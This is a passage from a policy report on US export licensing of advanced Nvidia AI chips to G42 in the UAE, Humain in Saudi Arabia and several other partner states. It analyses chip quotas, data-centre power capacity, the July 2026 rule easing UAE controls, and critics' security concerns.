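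Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these, which suggests some details were still open six months after the framework. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman urged Commerce to publish the requirements and set a timetable for delivering the chips, since better ones soon replace them.

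G42 welcomed the decision and immediately asked for more chips. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive who had worked to secure the deal, said the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

Nearly six more months passed before anyone confirmed a delivery. On 8 May 2026 Ambassador Al Otaiba told an audience in Washington that a "first batch of advanced chips" had arrived and that more would follow. Microsoft had already been running thousands of Nvidia's chips in the UAE under its Biden-era licences, so these can't have been the first such chips in the country, although The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) presented them that way. Al Otaiba presumably meant the first batch for G42, which is how Just Security understood the remark. He did not say how many chips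 had arrived or where they had gone.

Just Security found that this batch was all G42 had received by July 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the United States eased its export controls on the UAE that month. The 35,000 figure was then no longer a firm limit on what G42 could buy. The number of chips G42 has received since is not public.

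### How far 35,000 chips would go

The size of the campus helps in judging these quantities. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, calculated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Combs in *UAE chip deal*. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and other equipment. Soliman's memo implies the same ratio, roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt.

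At 2 kilowatts each, the reported 500,000 chips a year would use 1 gigawatt of additional capacity each year and fill the whole 5-gigawatt campus in five years. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would use 200 megawatts annually, the same capacity the partners planned to open first.

| | Chips | Power at 2 kW per chip | What 35,000 chips would be as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised for G42, November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 70 MW | 100% |
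| G42's reported yearly share | 100,000 | 200 MW | 35% |
| Reported yearly total for the UAE | 500,000 | 1,000 MW | 7% |
| Full campus | 2.5 million | 5,000 MW | 1.4% |

The percentages overstate what was delivered to G42. The reported quota was to start in 2025, so G42 would have been due 200,000 chips over two years by the end of 2026, and the authorisation covers less than a fifth of that. The 35,000 is also the number G42 had permission to buy, and there is no figure for its confirmed deliveries. On the other hand, the 7 percent leaves out the American companies, which were supposed to get four-fifths of the total. Microsoft's September licences covered about 5,000 GB300s. Tom's Hardware valued the autumn licences at tens of billions of dollars, far more than Microsoft's chips could account for, but nobody has published the number of chips involved.

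When the US government publicly announced a 1-gigawatt data centre, it signalled that it expected to license chips on roughly the scale in the leaked draft, because a data centre that size needs around half a million chips to be worth building. It did not say by when it would license them or who would own them.

The figure of two kilowatts per chip is approximate. Just Security says that 35,000 Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, or nearly 2.9 kilowatts each. The figures may differ partly because Heim's estimate is for the B200, while the licence is for the GB300, a newer model that draws more power. At 2.9 kilowatts each, the authorised chips would fill half of the first 200 megawatts instead of about a third.

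### Why the units must stay separate

Officials, companies and analysts have described the Emirati projects in chips, A100 equivalents, H100 equivalents and megawatts, so the same purchase can look small or large depending on the unit. By the performance measure in US export rules, 35,000 GB300s are equal to about 132,000 H100s or 420,000 A100s. G42's licence for 35,000 GB300s was therefore larger than Microsoft's for 60,400 A100 equivalents, even though the number is smaller.

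Fortune (2025) similarly confused A100 equivalents with actual chips, reporting that Microsoft had built up "more than 21,000" Nvidia chips under Biden. The figure was 21,500 A100 equivalents, and the actual number of chips must have been lower because some were H100s and H200s, which are much more powerful than the A100.

Even two figures in H100 equivalents may not be comparable. The research group Epoch AI projects in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi will provide 253,000 H100 equivalents. If the buildings hold about 100,000 GB300s, the figure Chavez gives for the first phase, each GB300 is worth around 2.5 H100s. Under the export rules' measure, it is worth almost 3.8. The ratios probably differ because Epoch counts calculations on 8-bit numbers, while the export measure uses each chip's best score, which for the GB300 comes from 4-bit numbers, a format the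 H100 can't use.

Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of chip deliveries, because they show only how much electricity a site can use, and even an empty building can have a grid connection. The computing power per megawatt also increases as chips improve. Epoch expects the first gigawatt to deliver eight times as much computing power as the first 200 megawatts, with five times the electricity. Some figures, including Epoch's, count only the power that reaches the computing equipment, while others include cooling. A count of chips by model would be more useful for checking whether the United States delivered what it licensed, but neither government has published one.

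### Stargate UAE

The first gigawatt of the campus is called Stargate UAE, after the joint venture that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank formed to build data centres in the United States. The partners announced it a week after the framework. G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, using Nvidia GB300s, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that by October 2025 G42 was also in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and AMD, among others.

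At the launch the partners said they expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi investment fund Mubadala, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, The National (2025) reported. More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time of his statement. In June 2026 the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

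On 8 December 2026 Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that builds its data centres, announced that it had finished construction of the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the facility was entering commissioning, when engineers test the systems before customers use them, and that crews were preparing for the next phase. Al Mubarak's third-quarter date had already passed, and about three weeks remained to meet the original target of 2026.

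A photo caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the "first phase" as complete, meaning the 200 megawatts, but in May 2025 Commerce had used "Phase 1" for the whole gigawatt. These two buildings make up a fifth of that gigawatt and 4 percent of the planned campus.

Still, Khazna built quickly. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to June 2025, so Khazna put up the buildings in 18 months, during a war. According to an article in Just Security, connecting a data centre half that size in the UAE took an estimated average of 22 months before the war, though that figure includes the final steps that Khazna still has to complete.

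The dates also suggest that licensing did not delay the opening. Commerce authorised G42's chips a year before the buildings were ready, and the first batch arrived seven months before. G42 may have used those chips in one of its other data centres. Licences could still limit how many chips the new buildings hold. Semafor reported that the November authorisation gave G42 the chips it needed for the first phase, but by the estimates above, 35,000 chips would use only a third to a half of 200 megawatts. The remaining chips would have to come from American partners such as Oracle, or from G42's purchases since July.

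### The war and the new plan for the campus

The other 4.8 gigawatts are less certain. In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

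Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the project in response to Iranian attacks (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said a network of data centres across the country would probably replace the single ten-square-mile campus. Officials were also considering air defences, underground construction, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Stargate's first gigawatt, which Reuters priced at $30 billion, would go ahead at its existing site with extra protection.

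G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. The two accounts are compatible if the company was talking about the buildings already under way. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

Dispersal would make the project harder to destroy, but it would also change the plan the two presidents presented in May 2025 for one site where American companies would work side by side under common security rules. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and costs would probably rise. An analysis in Just Security modelled a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent increase in building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Under those assumptions, which the analysis describes as fairly conservative, a data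 centre in the UAE would earn less than one in the United States.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will be running in January 2028. Epoch based this partly on a satellite image from November 2025, three months before the war began, and assumed that work on the remaining buildings would start around the end of that year. In December 2026, Khazna was still preparing for its next phase. If the next buildings take 18 months, as the first two did, they will not be finished before the middle of 2028.

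## What changed when Washington eased its export controls on the UAE in July 2026?

From 10 July 2026, sellers could ship advanced AI chips to G42, the Emirati government and eight American companies in the UAE without a licence from BIS. Shipments to all other buyers in the country still needed one. BIS made the change in a rule that moved the UAE into the favoured Country Group A:5 and created a list of approved entities. G42's approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and BIS expects G42 either to become an American company by then or to apply again. The rule contains no new Emirati promise on security.

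### Why joining A:5 did not free the chips

Before July the UAE was in Groups D:3 and D:4. AI chips had needed a licence there since 2023 because the country was in D:4, the missile-technology group. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would, on its own, have ended that requirement for every buyer in the country.

BIS prevented this by reinstating the requirement for the UAE alone. For the less powerful controlled chips, it amended the regulations to name the UAE. For the most powerful ones, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains, it relied on the worldwide licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had left in the regulations. BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement in most of the world, but applied it to the UAE even while giving the country more favourable treatment.

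A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the final recipient and all end users are approved entities. The same test applies to transfers within the UAE, so G42 cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. The rule covers only goods sent to the UAE or transferred within it, so the approval does not extend to chips for data centres elsewhere. It therefore does not support the "abroad" part of Just Security's statement that companies like G42 could now build some of the world's biggest data centres "at home and abroad".

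For other goods, much of the benefit of A:5 comes from a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). It lets exporters who meet certain conditions send many sensitive items, including some military equipment and satellites, without an individual licence. In the UAE, only approved entities can receive goods this way.

A few changes apply more widely. Exporters can now show drones covered by missile controls at Emirati trade fairs without applying for a licence, and American companies can support the UAE's drone programmes. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, notes that Emirati government bodies now also appear to qualify for a licence exception covering cybersecurity items, including intrusion software and network surveillance tools. BIS had not drawn attention to this effect.

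The UAE is an unusual member of A:5 because it belongs to none of the four traditional international export control regimes. BIS vets recipients in the UAE by name, whereas it trusts most other A:5 states as a whole.

### Who can receive chips without a licence

The Federal Register notice divides the approved entities into three classes:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. They can receive AI chips without a licence and other goods under STA. The approval does not extend to state-owned companies, or to the agencies' contractors and grantees.
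- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which runs the group's cloud business. They can receive AI chips without a licence but cannot use STA.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries. They can receive the chips and use STA, for example to import thermal cameras for guarding data centres.

Only the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire. The Emirati armed forces therefore have a more secure right to American AI chips than G42, for which the two governments spent two years negotiating. If G42's approval lapsed, government agencies could still buy chips, but the exclusion of contractors should stop them from handing the chips to G42 to use on their behalf.

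The list includes G42's holding company and G42 Cloud Technology but not Khazna, which builds the group's data centres. BIS approved all subsidiaries of the eight American companies but not all of G42's. Khazna would need its own approval to be the final recipient or an end user of chips, though probably not just to own the building that houses them.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, received a weaker privilege. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. That statement appears in the rule's introductory explanation, not in the regulations themselves. These shipments still need individual review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). MGX has also done business with a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm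 MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within another five days. For commercial applicants, the decision depends on US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. The secretaries of defence and energy, whose departments normally help review export licences, have no stated role. The rule does not specify what happens if the commerce secretary misses the deadline.

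### A shipment to G42 before and after

In early 2026, Nvidia would have needed a BIS licence to sell GB300s to G42. The sale would have counted towards the November 2025 ceiling and come with security and reporting requirements. Since July, the seller has been able to ship without applying to BIS for a licence, provided it checks that the recipient and all end users are on the list and that the sale does not break the separate rules on prohibited uses and users.

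| | November 2025 authorisation | July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | BIS licence | None needed while G42 is on the list |
| Quantity | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | No limit |
| Security conditions | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements", unpublished | None specific to G42 |
| Prohibited uses and users | General rules and any licence conditions | General rules |
| Expiry | Not published | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts |

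Under the general rules, exporters still need a licence to supply a Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary. They may also need one if they have reason to know that someone will use the chips to train AI models for a company from China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morgan Lewis notes that being aware of a high probability that something is true can legally count as knowing it.

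This rule on training is narrower than the ban in Microsoft's 2024 licence, which applied whatever the model's purpose. After July 2026 the general ban did not cover a Chinese company that wanted to train an ordinary commercial model, although BIS restricted the largest remote users again in November.

The easing may also have affected chips already in the country. Under a general provision of the export regulations, licence conditions stop binding the parties once the same goods can be shipped without a licence. This would release G42 and Microsoft from conditions on earlier deliveries, unless they had also accepted those conditions in a contract or another agreement.

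BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year. But a single licence can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the number of applications is a poor guide to the rule's importance.

### G42's deadline and its possible American owners

The deadline in the regulations is 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 10 April.

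The rule's introduction says that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" in time, they must apply to stay on the list. The regulations themselves do not mention nationality, and state only that the approval expires automatically "absent subsequent notice by BIS". On that wording, BIS could extend G42's approval even if the company were still Emirati, and the approval could lapse even if G42 had become American, if BIS issued no notice. To be sure of an answer before the deadline, the company would have to apply by about the beginning of March.

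BIS did not define "US company". Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors", which is a stricter standard than having a US headquarters.

The definition matters for security. American law restricts how "US persons" may help train AI models for Chinese military purposes. That term covers a company organised under American law, wherever it operates, but not an Emirati company with mostly American shareholders. Selling shares to Americans could therefore satisfy an ownership test without bringing G42 under those restrictions. A new American holding company might satisfy an incorporation test while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of G42.

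In July G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By early September it was in exploratory talks with potential investors about raising billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. The Next Web, also citing Bloomberg, reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions.

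G42's shareholders already include two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, alongside Mubadala. A majority sale would be a much larger step for a company that the UAE treats as a national champion. BIS could still remove an American-owned G42 from the list, so The Next Web goes too far when it argues that American ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that would not need renewing.

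Selling a controlling stake in G42 to Microsoft or Oracle might settle the matter more firmly. BIS approved the subsidiaries of the eight American companies with no expiry date, so G42 could then claim to be covered as a subsidiary. It might also gain STA. The rule does not define a subsidiary, and BIS would probably want a say before accepting such a claim.

Until April, G42 can buy as many chips as suppliers will sell it, and the deadline gives it a reason to buy early. The rule restricts exports and transfers, so G42 would not have to return chips if its approval lapsed. But it needs somewhere to run them, and the 200 megawatts that Khazna has just built would support roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips at 2 to 2.9 kilowatts each. Any chips beyond that would sit idle and lose value as newer chips came out.

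### The reasons the government gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's military partnership with the United States. The Biden administration had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India shared. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cited Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

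The economic reasons included trade, Emirati investment in the United States and the May 2025 framework. BIS said the UAE had "reaffirmed" its investment promises under the framework, including a promise to match its own data centres with investment in American ones. BIS announced no new deadline or amount for these investments.

BIS praised the UAE's export control system and its commitment to preventing diversion, and mentioned the American export control officer stationed there, but did not identify any recent improvement in chip security. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, welcomed the upgrade as recognition of decades of cooperation and listed trade figures and defence ties, but no new safeguards. The timing and the stated reasons suggest that the upgrade was mainly a reward for an ally in wartime.

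### What did the rule give away?

The main argument against the rule, made by Just Security, is that the United States gave up oversight of technology transfers while the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42's Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned of "massive national security risks" and expected the change to slow data centre construction in the United States.

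Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, pressed Lutnick for evidence in a letter of 19 August (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked how the UAE had changed its conduct, particularly towards China, and whether the State, Energy and Defense departments had approved the upgrade. They also requested the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. The letter wrongly associates Groups D:3 and D:4 with US arms embargoes, which D:5 covers. Their request for evidence is still fair, because BIS published no assessment of the risk that chips would reach China.

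Lawyers who advise exporters describe a more modest change. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that a company missing from the list "gains nothing" from the UAE's new status. That is right for chips and for licence exception STA, but such a company can benefit from some other licence exceptions. Morgan Lewis writes that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of AI chips to the UAE. Egan and colleagues, who advise similar clients, call the rule a "meaningful liberalization" with limits.

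These readings of the text are accurate, but they don't address the critics' objection, because a rule that exempts only a few buyers can still exempt most of the chips. Most companies in the UAE have no plans to buy chips by the tens of thousands, but G42, OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft do, and all four are on the list.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected the criticism, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and saying the decision would improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42 said separately that it remained committed to "rigorous safeguards" but did not name any.

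G42 had some safeguards in place by July, and the United States had received something over the life of the deal. The best evidence for this dates from before the rule. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after the two governments met on 26 March 2026, the State Department acknowledged that G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the security rules announced in 2025, was already operating. G42 and its American partners were also exploring a system that would show US officials how G42's chips were being used.

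However, BIS did not make these safeguards a condition of the approval, although the State Department had tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance" at the March meeting. The rule does not require G42 to keep its security rules in force, submit to audits or finish the monitoring system. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for economic affairs, had called the company's monitoring work "voluntary", in remarks that the UAE Embassy quotes. Before July, G42 had to satisfy BIS to get its next licence, but now a lapse in its voluntary safeguards would not by itself make the next shipment illegal.

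On the public record, the critics are right that the United States gave up its review of individual shipments and got no new security commitment in the rule. There may be private undertakings, but even senior members of Congress did not know, as the two lawmakers' request for the texts shows. The reported promise of American ownership would be a substantial concession if G42 carried it out. Its value for security would depend on how BIS defined a US company and whether the new owners had real control.

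Removing the licence also leaves more work for investigators after chips arrive. On 14 July, the day the Federal Register published the rule, the head of BIS told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and was asking Congress for money for 65.

The arrangement is purely administrative, and the United States can revise it at any time, according to Squire Patton Boggs. BIS did not have to consult the public before issuing the rule and would not have to before changing or reversing it. The threat of reversal is credible for G42 because its approval ends in April unless BIS acts. To act against the armed forces or the American companies, BIS would have to take the more awkward step of removing a partner from the list.

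## What have Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other partner states been offered?

Saudi Arabia received the offer closest to the UAE's. In November 2025 it signed an AI partnership with the United States, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, the same limit as G42's. Humain's chief executive had assured American officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment. But the July 2026 easing applied only to the UAE, so Humain still needs licences from BIS.

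Outside the Gulf, chips were rarely the main offer. Malaysia agreed to align its export controls with American ones in a trade agreement about tariffs. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed technology agreements in 2025, but their companies could already buy advanced AI chips without a licence.

### Saudi Arabia's first announcements

Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States when President Trump began his Gulf tour in Riyadh in May 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The kingdom had just launched a new company, Humain, which announced several large deals within days. Nvidia described a plan for Saudi data centres of up to 500 megawatts, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. At 2 kilowatts each, the first 18,000 GB300s would use about 36 megawatts, or 7 percent of that capacity. Humain also agreed a $10 billion deal with AMD, Nvidia's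 main American rival, for another 500 megawatts.

These deals came with fewer visible safeguards than the Emirati ones. Chavez found that, as of October 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia had not announced an agreement like the May 2025 framework, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia had disclosed a security contract with Humain like the IGAA. Oversight seemed to depend on ordinary export controls, Saudi regulation and the companies' own compliance departments.

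The two main projects also differ in who runs the chips. Amazon Web Services (AWS) will operate the cloud in its joint "AI Zone" with Humain, using its own servers, while Humain will run the Nvidia data centres itself. The US government can easily enforce its laws against an American operator that rents computing power to a barred customer. Where Humain is the operator, the government relies much more on the conditions in the export licence and on its ability to refuse future licences.

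### What the two governments signed in November 2025

Saudi Arabia waited six months for its first announced authorisation. In late October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was confident that it would come because the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin told Bloomberg (*Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025).

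This promise was easier to make than G42's because Humain was five months old and had no long-standing Chinese infrastructure to remove. It also covered only one company's dealings with one supplier, Huawei, and left wider American concerns unaddressed. Fortune (2025) noted that Saudi Arabia had defence technology transfer agreements with China and that the state oil company, Aramco, had spoken openly about using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

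Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met Trump at the White House on 18 November. The next day, the Saudi foreign minister and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'*, 2025). The State Department said the partnership includes "the supply of advanced semiconductors", data centres, AI applications and investment (MLex, *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit describes an AI memorandum of understanding, probably the same agreement, that would give the kingdom American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence".

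In these descriptions, the governments gave no number of chips and did not mention China. They said they wanted to "deepen shared security commitments", according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, but did not list them. The UAE's public promises in May on diversion and customer checks were somewhat more specific. The full text of the Saudi partnership does not appear to be public and may contain similar terms.

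It is also hard to tell what Saudi Arabia gave for the chips in particular. During the same visit, the crown prince raised the investment commitment to almost $1 trillion, and the two leaders signed a defence agreement. Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets, and the governments completed negotiations on civil nuclear energy. The investment pledge could have been made in return for the chips or any of these other items.

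The U.S. Department of Commerce authorised Humain's purchases on 19 November, on the same terms as G42's. It promised that BIS would monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis" but did not explain how. The people who discussed the approvals with Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* declined to give details of the security conditions. American law keeps most information about individual licences confidential, so another government hoping for the same deal cannot look up what Humain had to accept.

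### 35,000 chips against a plan for 600,000

Earlier on the day of the authorisation, Humain had said it planned to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips. The authorised number is less than 6 percent of that.

The gap is real but smaller than the comparison suggests. According to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, the new plan covered sites in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia, and chips that stay in the United States need no export licence. Humain did not say how many chips would go to each country. It planned for "up to" 600,000 over three years, so both figures are ceilings, and Commerce could grant more licences in that time.

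Humain's other announcements that week are a better sign of how many chips it wanted in Saudi Arabia. Elon Musk announced that xAI and Humain would build a 500-megawatt data centre there with Nvidia chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, it would hold about 250,000, seven times the authorised number. *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (Amazon, 2025) describes the two companies' plan to deploy up to 150,000 AI chips, some from Nvidia and some of Amazon's own Trainium design. Commerce's authorisation was for Humain's purchases, so it does not show how many chips Amazon or xAI were allowed to import.

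### Humain's position at the end of 2026

Humain received at least some of Nvidia's chips in December 2025, within weeks of the authorisation, according to Just Security. Nobody confirmed a delivery to G42 until May 2026. By the end of August 2026, Humain was also serving customers from AMD systems in the kingdom, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It also has a partnership with Qualcomm. Buying from several suppliers protects Humain if Nvidia runs short, but Washington could still block sales from all three because they are American companies.

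In October 2026 Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, announced another expansion, of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. The first phase was due to start before the end of the year and the larger deployments in mid-2027, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, or about 60 percent. That may make the licences easier to get, because American officials can deal directly with the main user.

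The October plan is also far smaller than the previous year's figures. If the chips are GB300s, Humain would need to have used less than a quarter of the 2025 ceiling for them to fit under it. Deployments in 2027 may well use newer models, and each chip would take up more of the ceiling.

Licences may not be the only constraint on Humain. Just Security describes a May 2026 Saudi podcast on which the company's executives presented ambitious plans but few details, drawing some mockery online. Even before the Iran war, Saudi officials had begun to talk more about using AI than about training new models. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported in September that Humain was preparing for a possible public share sale, which may soon give investors a closer look at its finances. No date or size had been announced.

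Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had personally championed the Gulf deals, left the company in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its existing contracts but pay more attention to compliance and to how customers use the chips. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute also expected the deals to survive, because they rest on agreements between governments. But those agreements have not yet led to a licence for Humain, and the turmoil at Nvidia gave members of Congress a new argument for stricter chip controls.

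### Qatar

Qatar has played a smaller part in these deals. Trump visited Doha on the same tour in May 2025, but the November authorisations went only to an Emirati and a Saudi company. Qatar is in Group D:4, as the UAE was until July 2026, so its buyers have needed a licence for advanced AI chips since 2023.

In late 2025, AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment* found that Qatar was putting more emphasis on data centres and was interested in quantum computing. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund strengthened the data-centre plans in December 2025, when its new AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield.

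Qatar made its clearest security commitment as part of a group. On 15 November 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains, with the United States and eight other partners, including Israel and the UAE. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure the signatories need to protect, along with shared aims and a plan for working groups. This is general cooperation and does not entitle Qatar to a particular number of chips.

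### Malaysia's promise on export controls

Malaysia made the most sweeping written promise on export controls, and it did so without a promise of chips in return. The US and Malaysian governments' *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, is mainly about tariffs. Its Article 5.2 deals with export controls, sanctions and investment security. Under it, Malaysia must:

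- "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and make sure that its companies do not undermine them or "backfill", which means selling a customer what American firms no longer may;
- cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List and on the Treasury's sanctions lists;
- explore a way to screen foreign investment for security risks.

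The first duty is broad because it commits Malaysia to follow export controls that Washington writes alone. A country normally writes its own controls or agrees them with others in a group where it has a say. The phrase "in force" could cover only the controls of October 2025 or also any that BIS adopts later. Malaysia would act "through its domestic regulatory process", so its own officials and lawmakers would still have to turn the promise into rules.

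The United States gave much less in the same article. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers export controls and investment reviews. This is the closest the main text comes to an offer on chips, and it doesn't require Washington to do anything. Elsewhere in the agreement, Malaysia received a revised tariff rate and agreed to facilitate about $70 billion of investment in the United States over ten years, "to the extent practicable".

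The two governments described the clause differently. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet* mentions only "cooperating on export controls", which sounds milder than the duty in the text. Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) evidently expected objections at home. The second question in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), published within days of the signing, is whether Article 5.2 could undermine Malaysian sovereignty.

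The agreement has the form of a binding treaty, unlike most of the Gulf documents. Thompson Hine's *U.S., Malaysia Sign Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2025) noted that it still had to go to both countries' legislatures after it was signed, and its terms take effect 60 days after the governments confirm in writing that they have completed their legal procedures. Either side can leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement provides no tribunal to settle disputes. A government that thinks the other has broken a promise should first seek consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law, for example by raising tariffs.

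Later events suggest that the clause earned Malaysia little goodwill on chips. At the time of signing, most buyers in Malaysia could import advanced AI chips without a licence. In November 2026, a year after Malaysia offered to police American controls, BIS put the country on the list of those that need a licence, because of the risk of diversion.

### Armenia and Kazakhstan

Armenia and Kazakhstan look more like the Gulf states, because both are in Group D:1 and needed licences under the 2023 rule. In August 2025 Armenia signed a memorandum with the United States on AI and semiconductors, at the Washington summit where it and Azerbaijan moved towards peace. That November, Firebird, an American company building a data centre in Armenia, announced that the US government had approved its purchase of Nvidia chips. In the same month, at a Central Asian summit in Washington, Kazakhstan announced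 plans to buy up to $2 billion of Nvidia's chips.

American officials could attach conditions to the licences for Armenia and Kazakhstan or withhold them, as they could with Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Washington could therefore bargain over the chips themselves, whereas the Malaysian agreement was a tariff deal with a security clause. However, the licence conditions are confidential here too, and the sale announcements do not show what the buyers had to promise about China or security. Neither country can match the Gulf's investment pledges, so Washington's reasons were probably more diplomatic. Armenia has been trying to depend less on Russia, and Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China.

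### Partners that did not need a licence

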